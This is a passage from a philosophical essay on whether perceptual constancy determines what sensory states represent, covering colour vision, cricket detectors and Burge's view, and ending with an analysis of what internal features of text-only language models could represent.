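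*The brightest region in view* is a stronger rival than the proximal disjunction, the long list of stimuli that Schulte's naturalness condition excludes. It is a single condition, it covers pairs of luminances that no ancestor encountered, such as 5 and 2.5, and we can state it without mentioning white surfaces. Neander's counterfactuals support it too. When A's luminance was 6, R would still have occurred if it had been 3, as long as A's region was still the brightest.

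A shared relation also undermines the argument that seemed to favour distal causes in colour vision because they involve fewer alternatives. In the example of surfaces that look red, the distal cause was a disjunction of five kinds of surface, and the proximal cause was a disjunction of up to 500 patterns of light. If all 500 patterns contain the same relation, the proximal cause is that one relation, while the distal cause is still a disjunction of five.

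If R represented the relation, it would be true under the uneven illumination, because B's region is the brightest. What we call an illusion would then be an accurate perception of the light.

### Is surface colour more natural than the ratio?

Schulte's theory would still select the surface if being white were a more natural property than being the brightest region. One reason to think so is that a region is the brightest only relative to other regions, whereas a surface seems to be white by itself.

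Balthazar first questions whether relations are less natural. Schulte explained naturalness as not being disjunctive, and *brightest* is not obviously disjunctive. Metaphysicians also count some relations, such as distance in space and time, among the most natural properties.

His longer answer comes from the chemistry of colour. A solid object gets much of its colour in a layer often only micrometres deep, where electrons absorb some of the incoming light. An electron in an atom can have only certain energies. It absorbs a photon, a unit of light, only if the photon's energy equals the gap between the electron's present level and an empty higher one. Photons of visible light have energies from about 1.77 to 3.1 electronvolts. An object whose atoms have gaps of 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts absorbs light of those two energies, and the rest passes back out to the eye.

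The light an electron absorbs depends on the gap between its energy and an empty level, not on its energy alone. An electron with an energy of 2 electronvolts absorbs no visible light if the only empty level is 4 electronvolts higher, but it absorbs 2-electronvolt photons if there is an empty level 2 electronvolts higher. The distal cause of a colour experience therefore involves relations between energies, much as the proximal cause involves relations between luminances. Balthazar finds it implausible that either cause is more natural than the other.

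The comparison is less convincing than it looks. The gap between two energy levels is a relation between parts of one atom, so the surface has it no matter what is nearby. But a region of light is the brightest only by comparison with its neighbours, and switching on a lamp at the edge of the scene could change that without changing the region. An opponent could answer that the candidate is the whole pattern of light, since the 2:1 ratio is internal to the pattern. But R is supposed to be about what is at A's position, and the whole pattern includes the light from B.

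Schulte could also leave the electrons aside and say that R represents reflectance, the surface's disposition to reflect a certain proportion of light. Philosophers usually regard this as a property the surface has in itself. Balthazar replies that surfaces have the same disposition for very different physical reasons. Electrons absorb the light in some surfaces, while in others molecules vibrate or rotate, or structures about as small as a wavelength of light make the waves reinforce or cancel one another. Likewise, one thing may be fragile because its atoms bond irregularly and another because its molecules hold together weakly. Philosophers disagree about whether such properties are natural, and David Lewis thought them relatively unnatural.

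However, luminance also has many physical bases, because different mixtures of wavelengths can add up to the same luminance. If having many physical bases makes a property less natural, it counts against both candidates. The two then seem about equally natural, and a tie is enough for the objection to succeed. Balthazar says that a tie leaves the content of R indeterminate, but under Schulte's last condition, R represents the nearer of two equally natural causes. R would then represent the light, which is worse for Schulte than indeterminacy.

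### Ancestors who lived under unchanging light

Balthazar gives an example of animals that can compensate for changes in lighting their ancestors never met. If the illumination was always 6 for the ancestors, every white surface had a luminance of 6, so both the surface and that luminance are normal causes of R. The luminance is itself a constant proximal pattern here, so no relation is needed.

If R represents a luminance of 6, the consequences are odd once the lighting begins to vary. When a descendant sees the same white surface under an illumination of 3, its visual system compensates and produces R, but R is false. The compensation that keeps the surface looking the same would therefore cause a misrepresentation.

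Balthazar thinks Schulte could accept this result or amend the theory so that a constancy mechanism counts only if ancestors used it. The case is also rather unlikely, since natural selection would not have favored a mechanism for coping with changes that never happened. More probably, the species inherited the mechanism from still earlier animals that did live under changing light, and Schulte could appeal to their history instead. The objection based on the ratio applies to animals whose lighting varies all the time, so it is not limited to such unlikely cases.

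### What human colour vision relies on

Balthazar uses the brightest-is-white rule as a simple model of what he calls the Proximal Surrogate Strategy, in which a visual system responds to a feature of the stimulus that stays constant when the surface does. He doesn't claim that people see by this rule. Other models use the average colour of the whole scene, on the assumption that scenes are grey on average. More recent ones combine all the information in the receptors' responses with assumptions about which surfaces and lights are likely.

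One well-studied surrogate is a ratio much like the one between A and B. The human eye has three classes of cone receptors, most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths respectively. For any two points in a scene, we can divide the long-wavelength cones' response to one point by their response to the other, and do the same for the other two classes. A change of lighting alters the responses but hardly affects these ratios. The tutorial *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* links this to the fact that natural lights and objects usually have broad spectra.

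*Misidentifying illuminant changes in natural scenes* (Nascimento and Foster, 2023) reports that cone ratios in natural scenes deviate from constancy by about 4 per cent on average, even when the lighting changes a great deal. Nascimento and Foster also tested whether people rely on these ratios. Five observers watched two copies of the same outdoor or urban scene while the simulated lighting changed. One copy changed as it really would have, while the experimenters adjusted the other to keep its cone ratios exactly constant, which a change of lighting alone would not have done. The observers had to say which copy showed only a change of lighting. They chose the adjusted copy 50 per cent of the time, the chance level, when the adjustment removed almost no deviation. This rose to about 75 per cent as the average deviation removed reached about 4 per cent, and then levelled off.

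The observers' judgements thus followed the proximal ratio even when this led them to misjudge the scene, just as the imaginary creature's state follows the brightest region. But the observers were judging what had changed, not what colour anything was. Nascimento and Foster note that the ratios cannot fully explain colour constancy because they do not depend on the overall colour of the scene.

Relations between surfaces may still explain more than they first seem to. In a common test of constancy, the observer adjusts a patch under one light until it looks cut from the same paper as a patch under another light. Buccella reports Foster's objection that observers could succeed just by matching how each patch relates to its neighbours, without ever recovering the colour of either patch. Buccella develops this into a general view that constancy is the capacity to track unchanging relations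 in the scene, or between the scene and the perceiver, and that patterns in the proximal stimulus specify those relations.

On a view like this, the creature's state might mean that A reflects twice as much light as B, which would still be a distal content because it concerns the surfaces. But constancy gives no reason to prefer this content, since the 2:1 ratio between the luminances is as constant as the 2:1 ratio between the reflectances and is causally closer to the state. Anyone who wants the distal relation to be the content needs a further argument, as Schulte does for colour.

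Balthazar's best empirical support comes from an experiment on shades of grey. In *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed people computer-generated scenes in which one patch was in shadow and another was usually under a lamp. People adjusted the second patch until it seemed the same shade as the first. They scored 0.32 on average, on an index where 1 means they matched the reflectances and 0 means they matched only the luminances. When the experimenters chose the surrounding surfaces so that contrast with the immediate surroundings no longer helped, the score fell to 0.09, close to the 0.04 that people scored with no useful cues. Removing shadows and shading made little difference. In these scenes, people's constancy depended almost entirely on one proximal relation, the contrast between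 a patch and its immediate surroundings.

Flachot and colleagues also tested a neural network trained to estimate reflectance. It scored 0.79 on the same scenes and relied mainly on shadows and shading. Silencing local contrast had no significant effect on it. So two systems can track the same surface property through different proximal relations. This gives us a reason to mention reflectance when we compare people with the network, but it doesn't settle what either system's states represent, because the opponent can say that each represents the relation it responds to.

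Other results count against identifying what people see with any one simple ratio. *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias* describes a study of 40 changes of illumination in which observers adjusted a colour until it looked grey. The cone ratios stayed almost constant, yet the observers' settings were closer to the light a real grey surface would have reflected than to the colour the ratios predicted. People can also cope with the kind of uneven lighting that misleads the imaginary creature. In *Human color constancy in cast shadows*, three observers showed about as much constancy inside a shadow (an average score of 1.16) as under a single light (1.08), where 1 is perfect constancy and higher scores mean overcorrection.

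Measurements of human colour constancy depend a good deal on the method. *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments* (Foster and Reeves, 2022) gives a typical value of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on more than 60 measurements. The figure can be much higher in ordinary surroundings. In *Color constancy in real-world settings* (Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj, 2024), 16 people in rooms with coloured filters on the windows tried to match the colour of a familiar possession from memory, choosing from 1,600 coloured chips. The average constancy was 93.9 per cent and the median 99.2 per cent. About half the time, people chose the same chip as in plain daylight.

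The ratios aren't perfectly constant either. Using images of 50 outdoor scenes, Foster and Reeves calculated how changes in daylight would affect an observer whose eyes had adapted to each change. In 60 per cent of the scenes, the apparent colour of at least 5 per cent of the surface area would change noticeably. In 80 per cent of the scenes, at least 5 per cent of the cone ratios between pairs of points would change noticeably. A surface's reflectance, by contrast, doesn't change with the daylight.

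This gives Schulte a small advantage, because he counts something as a normal cause only if it was present on every relevant ancestral occasion, and an exact ratio was not. But the opponent can propose a ratio of *about* 2:1, which is still one simple condition.

### Several cues and several senses

A better reply is that no single relation was present on every occasion, even approximately, because the visual system combines several. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model*, discuss three: the contrast between an object and its immediate surroundings, the colour of the brightest region, and the average colour of the scene. Their group had tested each in virtual reality by making it uninformative. To remove the first cue, they put the object on a surface whose colour stayed the same whatever the lighting.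 To remove the second, they added a bright object that always looked neutral. To remove the third, they added objects or changed the reflectances of existing ones. People's constancy declined when the first or third cue was removed. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues describe human constancy as integrating several partly redundant sources of information.

Suppose that a state R occurred on 20 ancestral occasions, always when a white surface was in view. The surface's region was the brightest on 16 of them and had the right contrast with its surroundings on 17, and at least one of these relations held every time. The conditions then compare as follows:

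| Condition | Occasions when R occurred |
|---|---|
| The surface was white | 20/20 |
| Its region was the brightest | 16/20 |
| Its region had the right contrast | 17/20 |
| Its region was the brightest or had the right contrast | 20/20 |

Neither relation is a normal cause on its own, so the reply defeats the simple version of the objection. But the disjunction *the brightest or the right contrast* was present every time, just as the white surface was. The opponent can therefore appeal to a disjunction again, and this one is much shorter than the list of every luminance the ancestors encountered.

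Schulte's naturalness condition has less force against such a short list. If three relations cover the 500 patterns of light in the example of the red surfaces, and the surfaces are of five physically different kinds, the proximal cause is less disjunctive than the distal one. Schulte could object that a relation and a kind of surface are not comparable units. That seems fair, but he would then have to say how to count them.

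However, a visual system that integrates cues doesn't respond whenever any one of them is present. It weights them differently in different scenes, so a strong contrast may outweigh a misleading bright region. The proximal condition for R is then some complicated function of the whole stimulus. Such a function always exists for a reliable visual system, because we can define the condition as being a stimulus that makes the system produce R. This condition is present whenever R is, but it is trivial, and being able to state it briefly doesn't make it natural.

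Balthazar's objection therefore needs a proximal relation that is simple enough to be natural and that actually produces the state. The brightest-is-white rule provides a simple relation, but human vision does not work that way. Richer models fit human vision better, but the more information they combine, the less likely it is that everything leading to R shares one natural property. Balthazar expects a realistic account of the distal cause to be just as complicated. That may be true of the electrons in a surface, but it isn't obviously true of reflectance, which we can describe as the proportion of light a surface reflects, without mentioning how any visual system estimates it.

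The objection is weakest where a state can be triggered through more than one sense, as the kangaroo rat's can. There may be one constant relation in the light and another in the sound, but an arrangement of brightness on the retina and a rhythm at the eardrum have no evident relation in common. The opponent has to join them with an "or", so the proximal candidate is again a disjunction. This time the snake is clearly more unified than the disjunction, and a defender of naturalness can reject the disjunction with some confidence.

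Schulte can't use that case to support his theory because it covers only perceptual states. Dretske's argument does extend to that case, but he had no naturalness condition that would let him reject the list.

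## Is constancy necessary or sufficient for representing the outside world?

Dretske and Schulte used constancy to decide which link in a causal chain a state represents. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge makes the stronger claim that constancy separates animals that perceive the world from those that only react to it. Schulte cites this claim in *The nature of perceptual constancies* (2021) as one reason philosophers have recently become so interested in constancy.

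### Perception and the registration of information

Burge contrasts perception with what he calls information registration. A state registers information if it correlates with some condition, usually because the condition causes it and the correlation serves a biological function. The taste of salt does this. A perceptual state also has accuracy conditions, which are the ways the world must be for the state to be accurate. We could assign accuracy conditions to almost anything, even a planet's position in its orbit, so Burge counts them only when scientists need them to explain the state.

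Burge thinks vision scientists do need them. Because retinal stimulation is ambiguous, the visual system has to favour causes that are common in the animal's surroundings. If the actual cause is unusual, the result is an illusion. A theory of vision therefore has to explain both accurate and inaccurate states, and he thinks the constancies make such a theory necessary.

Burge gives examples of impressive behaviour without perception in a lecture that Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese, *Tradução do original "Origins of Perception"*. An animal can reach a light by repeatedly turning towards the side of its body where the light is stronger, and salmon can travel thousands of miles back to where they spawn by following a series of chemical traces. Burge holds that we can explain both by the strength and bodily location of the stimulation, without supposing that any state of the animal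 is accurate or inaccurate about where the source is.

Burge calls constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception but only conjectures that they are necessary, according to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the lecture he says that sufficiency is trivial, because a *perceptual* constancy is by definition a capacity to perceive, and that necessity is mainly an empirical conjecture about the animals that exist. He adds that many kinds of stability aren't perceptual constancies, since every sensory system ignores some noise.

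Dretske asked which link in the causal chain a state represents, whereas Burge asks what makes a state representational at all. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. If any of three odours from a fish's home river produced the same internal state in the fish, Dretske's argument from multiple routes would favour the river over each odour as what the state represents, but Burge could still say that the fish only registers information. Someone could also agree with Burge that constancy makes a state representational but hold, with Balthazar, that the state represents a constant ratio in the light.

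Burge also rejects Dretske's use of biological function to explain error. A predator detector that gave many false alarms would often be inaccurate, but it might still help an animal survive, because the extra exercise could make the animal stronger and more agile. A defender of functions could call the exercise a side effect and say that the detector's function is to respond to predators. Burge replies that detection is not itself a biological function, because natural selection favours detection only for its contribution to fitness.

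### Shivering and seeing

In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* (2017), Adams and Maher argue that constancy mechanisms and simple sensory responses are too similar for only one of them to represent anything. Their example is shivering, which they say has the function of indicating a drop in an animal's core temperature. An animal can shiver when its temperature hasn't dropped, so shivering, like a constancy mechanism, can go wrong. If shivering represents nothing, Burge has to explain what makes constancy mechanisms different.

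One difference is that the constancy mechanism responds to something farther away. Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should turn a response into a representation. Burge says the mechanism separates reality from appearance, but Adams and Maher answer that it separates two equally real things, an object and a retinal image. The image isn't an appearance, because an appearance would already have to represent things as being a certain way.

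Another difference is that the stimulus between the object and the response varies. Adams and Maher give the example of a sphere, which has the same outline from every direction. If variation were what mattered, people might represent cubes but not spheres, which would be absurd. This example is weak because a sphere's image still shrinks as the sphere moves away, and because Burge's thesis is about the visual system's capacity to process varying images, which it has whether or not the images vary on a given occasion.

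Burge's best reply to the main argument is that perceptual errors need a different kind of explanation from errors such as a needless shiver. In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr describe the reasoning behind this reply but reject Burge's conclusion. A visual system goes beyond its data by relying on assumptions about the environment, and the same assumptions explain both its successes and its failures. For example, the brightest-is-white rule explains why white paper looks white in dim light and why a grey surface can look white. To explain the error about the grey surface, we have to compare the shade it appears to have with its actual shade, whereas we can explain a needless shiver just by saying what triggered it.

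The difference may still be small in some animals. In *Perception* (2014), Burge cites evidence that bumblebees achieve some colour constancy in the retina, with almost no processing. He can accept this because he distinguishes perception by the kind of processing, not the amount. But the example makes it harder to see why such a simple mechanism should have accuracy conditions if shivering has none.

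Adams and Maher's other argument starts from the fact that constancy is often incomplete. When people judge how big a distant object looks, their answers tend to fall between its real size and the size its retinal image would suggest. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, describes a 1902 experiment in which cords on a table looked parallel only when they spread apart with distance. She doubts that vision has the function of representing sizes and shapes accurately. Its function may be to guide action, in which case its states would be appropriate or inappropriate to the situation instead of accurate or inaccurate. The experiment alone doesn't establish this, since vision could still be estimating size even if its estimates are regularly too small.

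Adams and Maher object to a constancy mechanism's inability to correct the inaccuracy, not to the inaccuracy itself. They hold that a system is answerable to a standard in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it falls short, and that original representation, the kind that does not borrow its content from something else, requires this. On this view, a constancy mechanism alone is like a window that ought to be shut but can't shut itself, whereas a man who thinks he ought to shut his mouth can do so.

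Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, gives Burge a good reply to this requirement. A system that detects its own mistakes seems to need representations of its representations, and it is unclear why simple representations should depend on more complicated ones. Adams and Maher think social correction might be enough, and they mention disputed evidence that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls. But then a solitary animal with excellent eyesight would represent nothing unless it had some other way to correct itself.

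### Judging distance from the angle of the eyes

Ganson and colleagues argue that some perception involves no constancy mechanism. When both eyes fixate a nearby point, they turn inwards. The angle between their lines of sight then gives the distance. If the eyes are 6.5 cm apart and the angle is 7.4 degrees, a point straight ahead is about 50 cm away. The calculation requires no assumption about what the environment is usually like, and Burge himself treats this as a clear case of perception.

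Burge holds that there is a distance constancy, because a red circle, a blue square and a moving black object can all look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists recognise no such constancy. If any stability under changing stimulation counted, the burning quality of a pain would be a constancy too, since it can stay the same through slight changes in intensity. Burge could say that the pain's stability isn't perceptual. However, in the lecture that Barcellos translated, he declines to give a general account of how perceptual constancies differ from other stabilities, and without one his conjecture is hard to test.

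The same difficulty affects the claim that constancy is sufficient for representation. A fruit fly turns to follow movement in its surroundings, so it must distinguish that movement from the changes its own turning causes, which it can do using its motor signals. Psychologists call the resulting stability "direction constancy", but Ganson and colleagues expect Burge to say that the fly computes without representing anything. He would then have to deny that this is a genuine perceptual constancy, a denial they consider ad hoc.

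### What a cricket's neuron explains

Artiga challenges the claim that constancy is necessary by appealing to much simpler systems, arguing that many detectors are genuine representations. A detector is a mostly innate mechanism that produces a specific effect in response to a specific stimulus. For example, a cricket has 60 to 70 auditory receptors in its forelegs, and about a quarter of them respond mainly to high frequencies, including the ultrasound of hunting bats. These high-frequency receptors activate a neuron called AN2, whose firing makes the cricket steer away.

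Artiga argues that AN2's content helps explain how crickets escape. Flying away works because the neuron's activity correlates with bats, and natural selection connected that activity to the evasive movement because of this correlation. Dretske denied in 1988 that content explains such innate behaviour. He argued that moths would still flee if the state that bats now produce in them suddenly began to indicate mates. Artiga replies that a learned response would also persist until the animal had time to learn something else.

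This reply also helps Burge. Ganson and colleagues apply Dretske's test to instinctive behaviour that a constancy mechanism triggers, and conclude that the content of the triggering state does not help explain that behaviour either. If the test is unfair when applied to crickets, it is also unfair when applied to animals with constancy.

Artiga holds that detectors can also misrepresent. When a male moth flies into a pheromone trap, there is no female to attract him, but we can explain his behaviour by saying that his internal state represented one. Ants may also carry a living nestmate out of the nest if it doesn't give off the chemicals that normally mark it as alive. Different ant species recognise corpses by different chemicals, and some scatter the corpses while others bury or eat them. Saying that all these ants represent dead nestmates lets biologists group the mechanisms together.

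Burge's best answer is that registration and function already explain these cases. The moth follows the pheromone because following it usually led his ancestors to females, and the trap releases the same pheromone. The ants' mechanisms belong together because they all serve to remove corpses. Artiga responds that this explanation does not compete with an appeal to content if having content consists in having the right functions and correlations. But Burge denies that content consists in this, and Artiga had hoped to defend detectors without relying on any particular theory of content. Artiga's examples give a good reason to mention bats and corpses when explaining behaviour, but a weaker reason to think that the states have accuracy conditions in Burge's sense.

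Part of the dispute is about how to use the word "representation". Burge sees nothing wrong with a use broad enough to cover detectors, provided that nobody confuses it with his own.

### What a system with one route could represent

Suppose, as a simplification, that only one exact pattern of ultrasound normally makes a cricket's AN2 neuron fire, and that bats normally produce it. Real crickets hear bats at different volumes and from different directions. Dretske's argument relies on such variation, so it doesn't apply to the simplified case. Four answers remain to the question of what the firing represents, and they differ over what happens when a loudspeaker plays the sound or an electrode makes the neuron fire in silence.

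| Content of AN2's firing | Loudspeaker plays the ultrasound | Electrode makes AN2 fire |
|---|---|---|
| The ultrasound is present | True | False |
| Indeterminate between ultrasound and bat | No fact of the matter | False |
| None | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| A bat is present | False | False |

Dretske found proximal content the most modest kind of answer for his bacterium. Schulte's immediacy condition would favour it too, if the ultrasound is as natural a cause as the bat. Artiga doesn't prefer it, but he points out that it allows for misrepresentation, as with the electrode. Its drawback is that a cricket fleeing from a loudspeaker has made no mistake, even though there is nothing to flee from. Biologists would also have to stop saying that ants responding to different chemicals all represent the same thing.

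Indeterminate content is closer to Dretske's final position on the bacterium. Artiga considers some indeterminacy harmless, because *bat*, *predator* and *deadly flying mammal* explain the cricket's flight equally well. But these terms all describe the same animal, whereas a bat and its ultrasound are different things. If the content is indeterminate between the bat and the ultrasound, there is no answer to whether the loudspeaker has fooled the cricket.

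On Burge's view, the neuron registers information and has no content. In the lecture he is inclined to say that a capacity that cannot represent anything under varied stimulation could not be perceptual, whatever else is true of it. Adams and Maher's argument supports the same conclusion about the neuron, but they would not accept that adding a constancy mechanism is enough to give it content. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, whom Springle discusses, go further and explain even a frog's vision without content. Those who deny content must describe the cricket's error as a failure of function. Burge also must say where registration ends, which is difficult without a general account of perceptual constancy.

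The remaining answer is that the state gets its distal content from how the cricket uses it. Artiga attributes a view of this kind to Ruth Millikan and Carolyn Price, in which a state represents the condition that explains why the response to it normally succeeds. Fleeing from ultrasound helped ancestral crickets only because bats were making it, so on this view the neuron's firing means that a bat is present. Artiga generally describes the neuron this way, although he allows that further research might support ultrasound as the content instead.

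This answer counts the loudspeaker case as a mistake, but by the same reasoning the bacterium's magnet represents oxygen-free water, a conclusion Dretske thought far-fetched. It also implies that distal content doesn't require multiple routes. If use is enough to make a state about bats when there is one route, it should be enough when there are twenty, so the variety of proximal stimuli would no longer explain why the state is about bats.

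## What would count as separate routes for a network that receives only tokens?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that receive text and predict how it will continue. A text-only model receives nothing about a volcano except strings of symbols, and philosophers disagree about whether any of its internal states could be about the volcano itself. Dretske died in 2013, before anyone had built models of this kind, so applying his tests to them extends his view.

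### From text to features

Software first divides the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be a single token, while other words are split. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of "statistical", which might become "stat" and "istical".

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how the network then processes the tokens. It first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is initially the same wherever the token occurs. In each of a series of layers, a mechanism called attention then updates every token's list with information from other tokens, drawing more on the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the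 network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable.

A feature might be one number in these lists or a particular combination of many. Its proximal stimulus is the whole token sequence the network has received so far, since attention lets earlier tokens affect the feature. The embeddings are already inside the network, just as a photoreceptor's response is already inside the eye.

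### Four inputs about one eruption

Imagine a volcano called Mount Kessa and a feature, V, that becomes active in response to any of these inputs:

- s1: an English news report that Mount Kessa has erupted
- s2: a Japanese news report of the eruption
- s3: a witness's English message, full of misspellings such as "valcano" and "erruptd"
- s4: a table of measurements, with times, ash heights and tremor strengths but no sentences

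The causal chain runs from the eruption, through light, sound and tremors, to witnesses and instruments, then to writers, a text, a token sequence and finally V.

The four sequences have little in common. The Japanese report may share no words with the English one. A misspelling changes how the software splits a word into tokens, so "valcano" may not contain the token for "volcano". The table consists mostly of digits. If V occurs 20 times, five times by each route, and always because of an eruption, then Pr(eruption | V) is 20/20 and Pr(s1 | V) is 5/20. These are the same figures as for the tennis ball, so by Dretske's 1981 argument V does not represent any one of the four sequences.

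Having only one channel does not by itself rule out separate routes for the network. Dretske's 1986 organism could detect F through two different signs within one sense, and V has at least four signs of an eruption.

### Different wordings, same source

A route begins at the distal cause, so counting token sequences can overstate the number of routes. Suppose one news agency was the only source. The Japanese report is a translation of the agency's report, the misspelled message is a hasty copy of it, and the table takes its figures from it. There are four token sequences, but only one path from the eruption to the agency. Given V, the probability that the agency issued its report is 1, so Dretske's argument can't exclude that report from V's content. It could exclude the report only if some of the inputs came from people or instruments that did not rely on the agency.

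Independence also affects how much we can learn about the volcano from V. Suppose Mount Kessa erupts on 10 days in 1,000, and each of two newspapers reports an eruption on 90 per cent of those days and mistakenly reports one on 1 per cent of the other days. If one newspaper reports an eruption, the probability that it happened is about 0.48. If both report it and they work independently, the probability rises to about 0.99. If the second newspaper only copies the first, the probability stays at about 0.48, even if the second changes the wording.

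Even independent routes to V all pass through text, and most pass through a person who wrote that the volcano had erupted. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their training data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths. A rival content for V is therefore that *someone has reported an eruption of Mount Kessa*. If people wrote all four inputs, the probability of such a report given V is 20/20, the same as the probability of an eruption given V.

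Vision also has a shared link, since a tennis ball always affects the eye through light, but few people conclude that we see only light. The patterns of light from a ball at different distances have no obvious property in common, although Balthazar thinks we may find one in cases like colour. Reports of the eruption do have an obvious common property, since they all mean that Mount Kessa has erupted. This makes the report a much more natural rival than a list of token sequences, and Schulte's naturalness condition would not easily exclude it.

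But the report is not strictly a proximal rival. The same tokens could mean something else in another language. Whether a sequence is a report of an eruption depends on its writer and on the history of a language, both of which lie outside the network. Anyone who holds that V represents reports therefore accepts that it represents something beyond the network's input surface, though nearer than the volcano.

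The table might also exclude the report as V's content, because a monitoring station's software could write the table without anyone reporting an eruption. If five of V's 20 occurrences arose this way, the probability that someone had reported an eruption, given V, would be only 15/20. An opponent would have to widen the rival content to *a report or an instrument's record of an eruption*, which is a disjunction, though a short one. So even a text-only network can have a route that avoids testimony. But every route goes through text, and the network presumably learned what such tables indicate from the sentences people wrote around them.

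### A fabricated report

Dretske's test of the severed link, which he used to show that people hear the doorbell and not the button, gives a less favourable result for the volcano. Suppose someone invents an eruption and publishes a convincing report of it. If this report matches a true one token for token, V must become active, because a network with fixed weights responds to the same sequence in the same way. Five fabricated English news reports would change the probabilities as follows, assuming that people wrote all the inputs:

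| Condition | Given V, before the fabrications | Given V, after them |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Kessa has erupted | 20/20 | 20/25 |
| Someone has reported an eruption | 20/20 | 25/25 |
| The input is an English news report | 5/20 | 10/25 |

V no longer carries the information that Mount Kessa has erupted, but it still carries the information that someone has reported an eruption. By Dretske's test, V primarily represents the report and only secondarily represents the eruption. The network is like a driver who sees the needle of the fuel gauge but not the petrol. The report, which lies between the eruption and the tokens, is the only candidate left for primary representation, because the link to the eruption is severed and the wording varies too much for V to represent any one token sequence.

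The severed-link test is biased towards nearer links, as Dretske knew. A good enough hologram of a tennis ball would give the same result for vision. His answer for perception was that the state carries no information about the particular nearer link, but this answer doesn't work for V, because V does carry information about the report.

The link between words and things also fails far more often than the link between objects and light. Williams points out that a word's occurrence is often "radically decoupled" from that of its referent, since people write about things that are absent, past, future, merely possible, false or fictional. A novel set on the slopes of Mount Kessa might activate V in every chapter. Training could make V less responsive to novels, which usually contain other signs that they are fiction, but it could not make V distinguish a perfect fabrication from the truth.

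The world can also change while the text stays the same. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that nobody retrains would still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The completion would be false, but it would still be the best prediction of what people write. Similarly, an eruption that nobody recorded would leave V inactive.

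When Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply informational theories to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they mention Dretske's proposal that a state gets its content during a learning period. Training is the natural candidate for V's learning period, but nobody made sure that every training text about an eruption of Mount Kessa followed a real eruption. If some of those texts were novels or hoaxes, then even during training V did not carry the information that the volcano had erupted.

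Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, more promisingly, that a sufficiently capable network could form hypotheses about what produced its text, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They are replying to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate the people at either end without ever seeing what they write about. If two independent reports agree on the time of an eruption and the height of the ash, the best explanation is usually that the volcano erupted. A network that used this explanation to predict a third report would benefit from distinguishing the eruption from the reports. V as described so far doesn't do this, because a single report is enough to activate it.

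### Uranium, Peano and Izzy

People also depend on words for much of what they know. Most people have never directly encountered enriched uranium, yet they can think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models are in a similar position, because writers interact with the world, the world affects what they write, and a model trained on their text becomes another link in a chain of testimony. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise observe that cats cause text about cats, which causes activity in the network.

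Knowing that such a chain exists is not enough to tell which link V represents, because the chain connects V to the writers and their reports as well as to the volcano.

The comparison with testimony is more useful as a check on Dretske's argument. Of his three routes to the belief that Elmer died, only seeing the death does not involve words. In a town where nobody saw the death and everyone learned of it from the newspaper or a friend, the probability that someone told the believer, given the belief, is 1. Dretske's argument then no longer rules out the content *someone has said that Elmer died*. But the townspeople believe that Elmer died, not just that someone has said so. So either their belief gets its content in some other way, or it is enough that they *could* have learned of the death without words.

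If the possibility of another route is enough, people differ from text-only models. A person who has only read about Mount Kessa could travel there and watch it erupt, whereas the model would first need a new kind of input. However, that possibility can't explain how people think about the distant past, which nobody can visit.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give an example with only one route. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he still says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that his word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model trained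 on the same sentence might inherit the same connection. On this account, one route is enough if it has the right history.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it much as other people would. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most readers to agree that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano. If so, having only a text channel does not prevent one's words from referring to things in the world.

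Whether the same is true of a language model depends on whether it belongs to a linguistic community, a question Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. One worry is that a speaker must intend to use a name as others do. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design, which makes it reproduce patterns in its training data, can take the place of that intention, while Jessica Pepp argues that borrowing a name's reference requires no intention. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's view that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but holds that a model's outputs can still have meaning and truth-value.

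These arguments are about words, and V is not a word. Nobody uses V to communicate, and it responds to two languages and a table. The history of the name "Mount Kessa" might determine what the model's output refers to without settling whether V is about the volcano or about reports. Similarly, the history of the name "Peano" doesn't settle which link in a causal chain a given state of Luke's brain represents.

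Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that language models' internal states can be about the world. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they acknowledge that the models' complete dependence on human intermediaries is "a substantial difference from the biological case." They don't think this settles the question, because on their view a state's content also depends on what training selected the state for.

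### What training selects for

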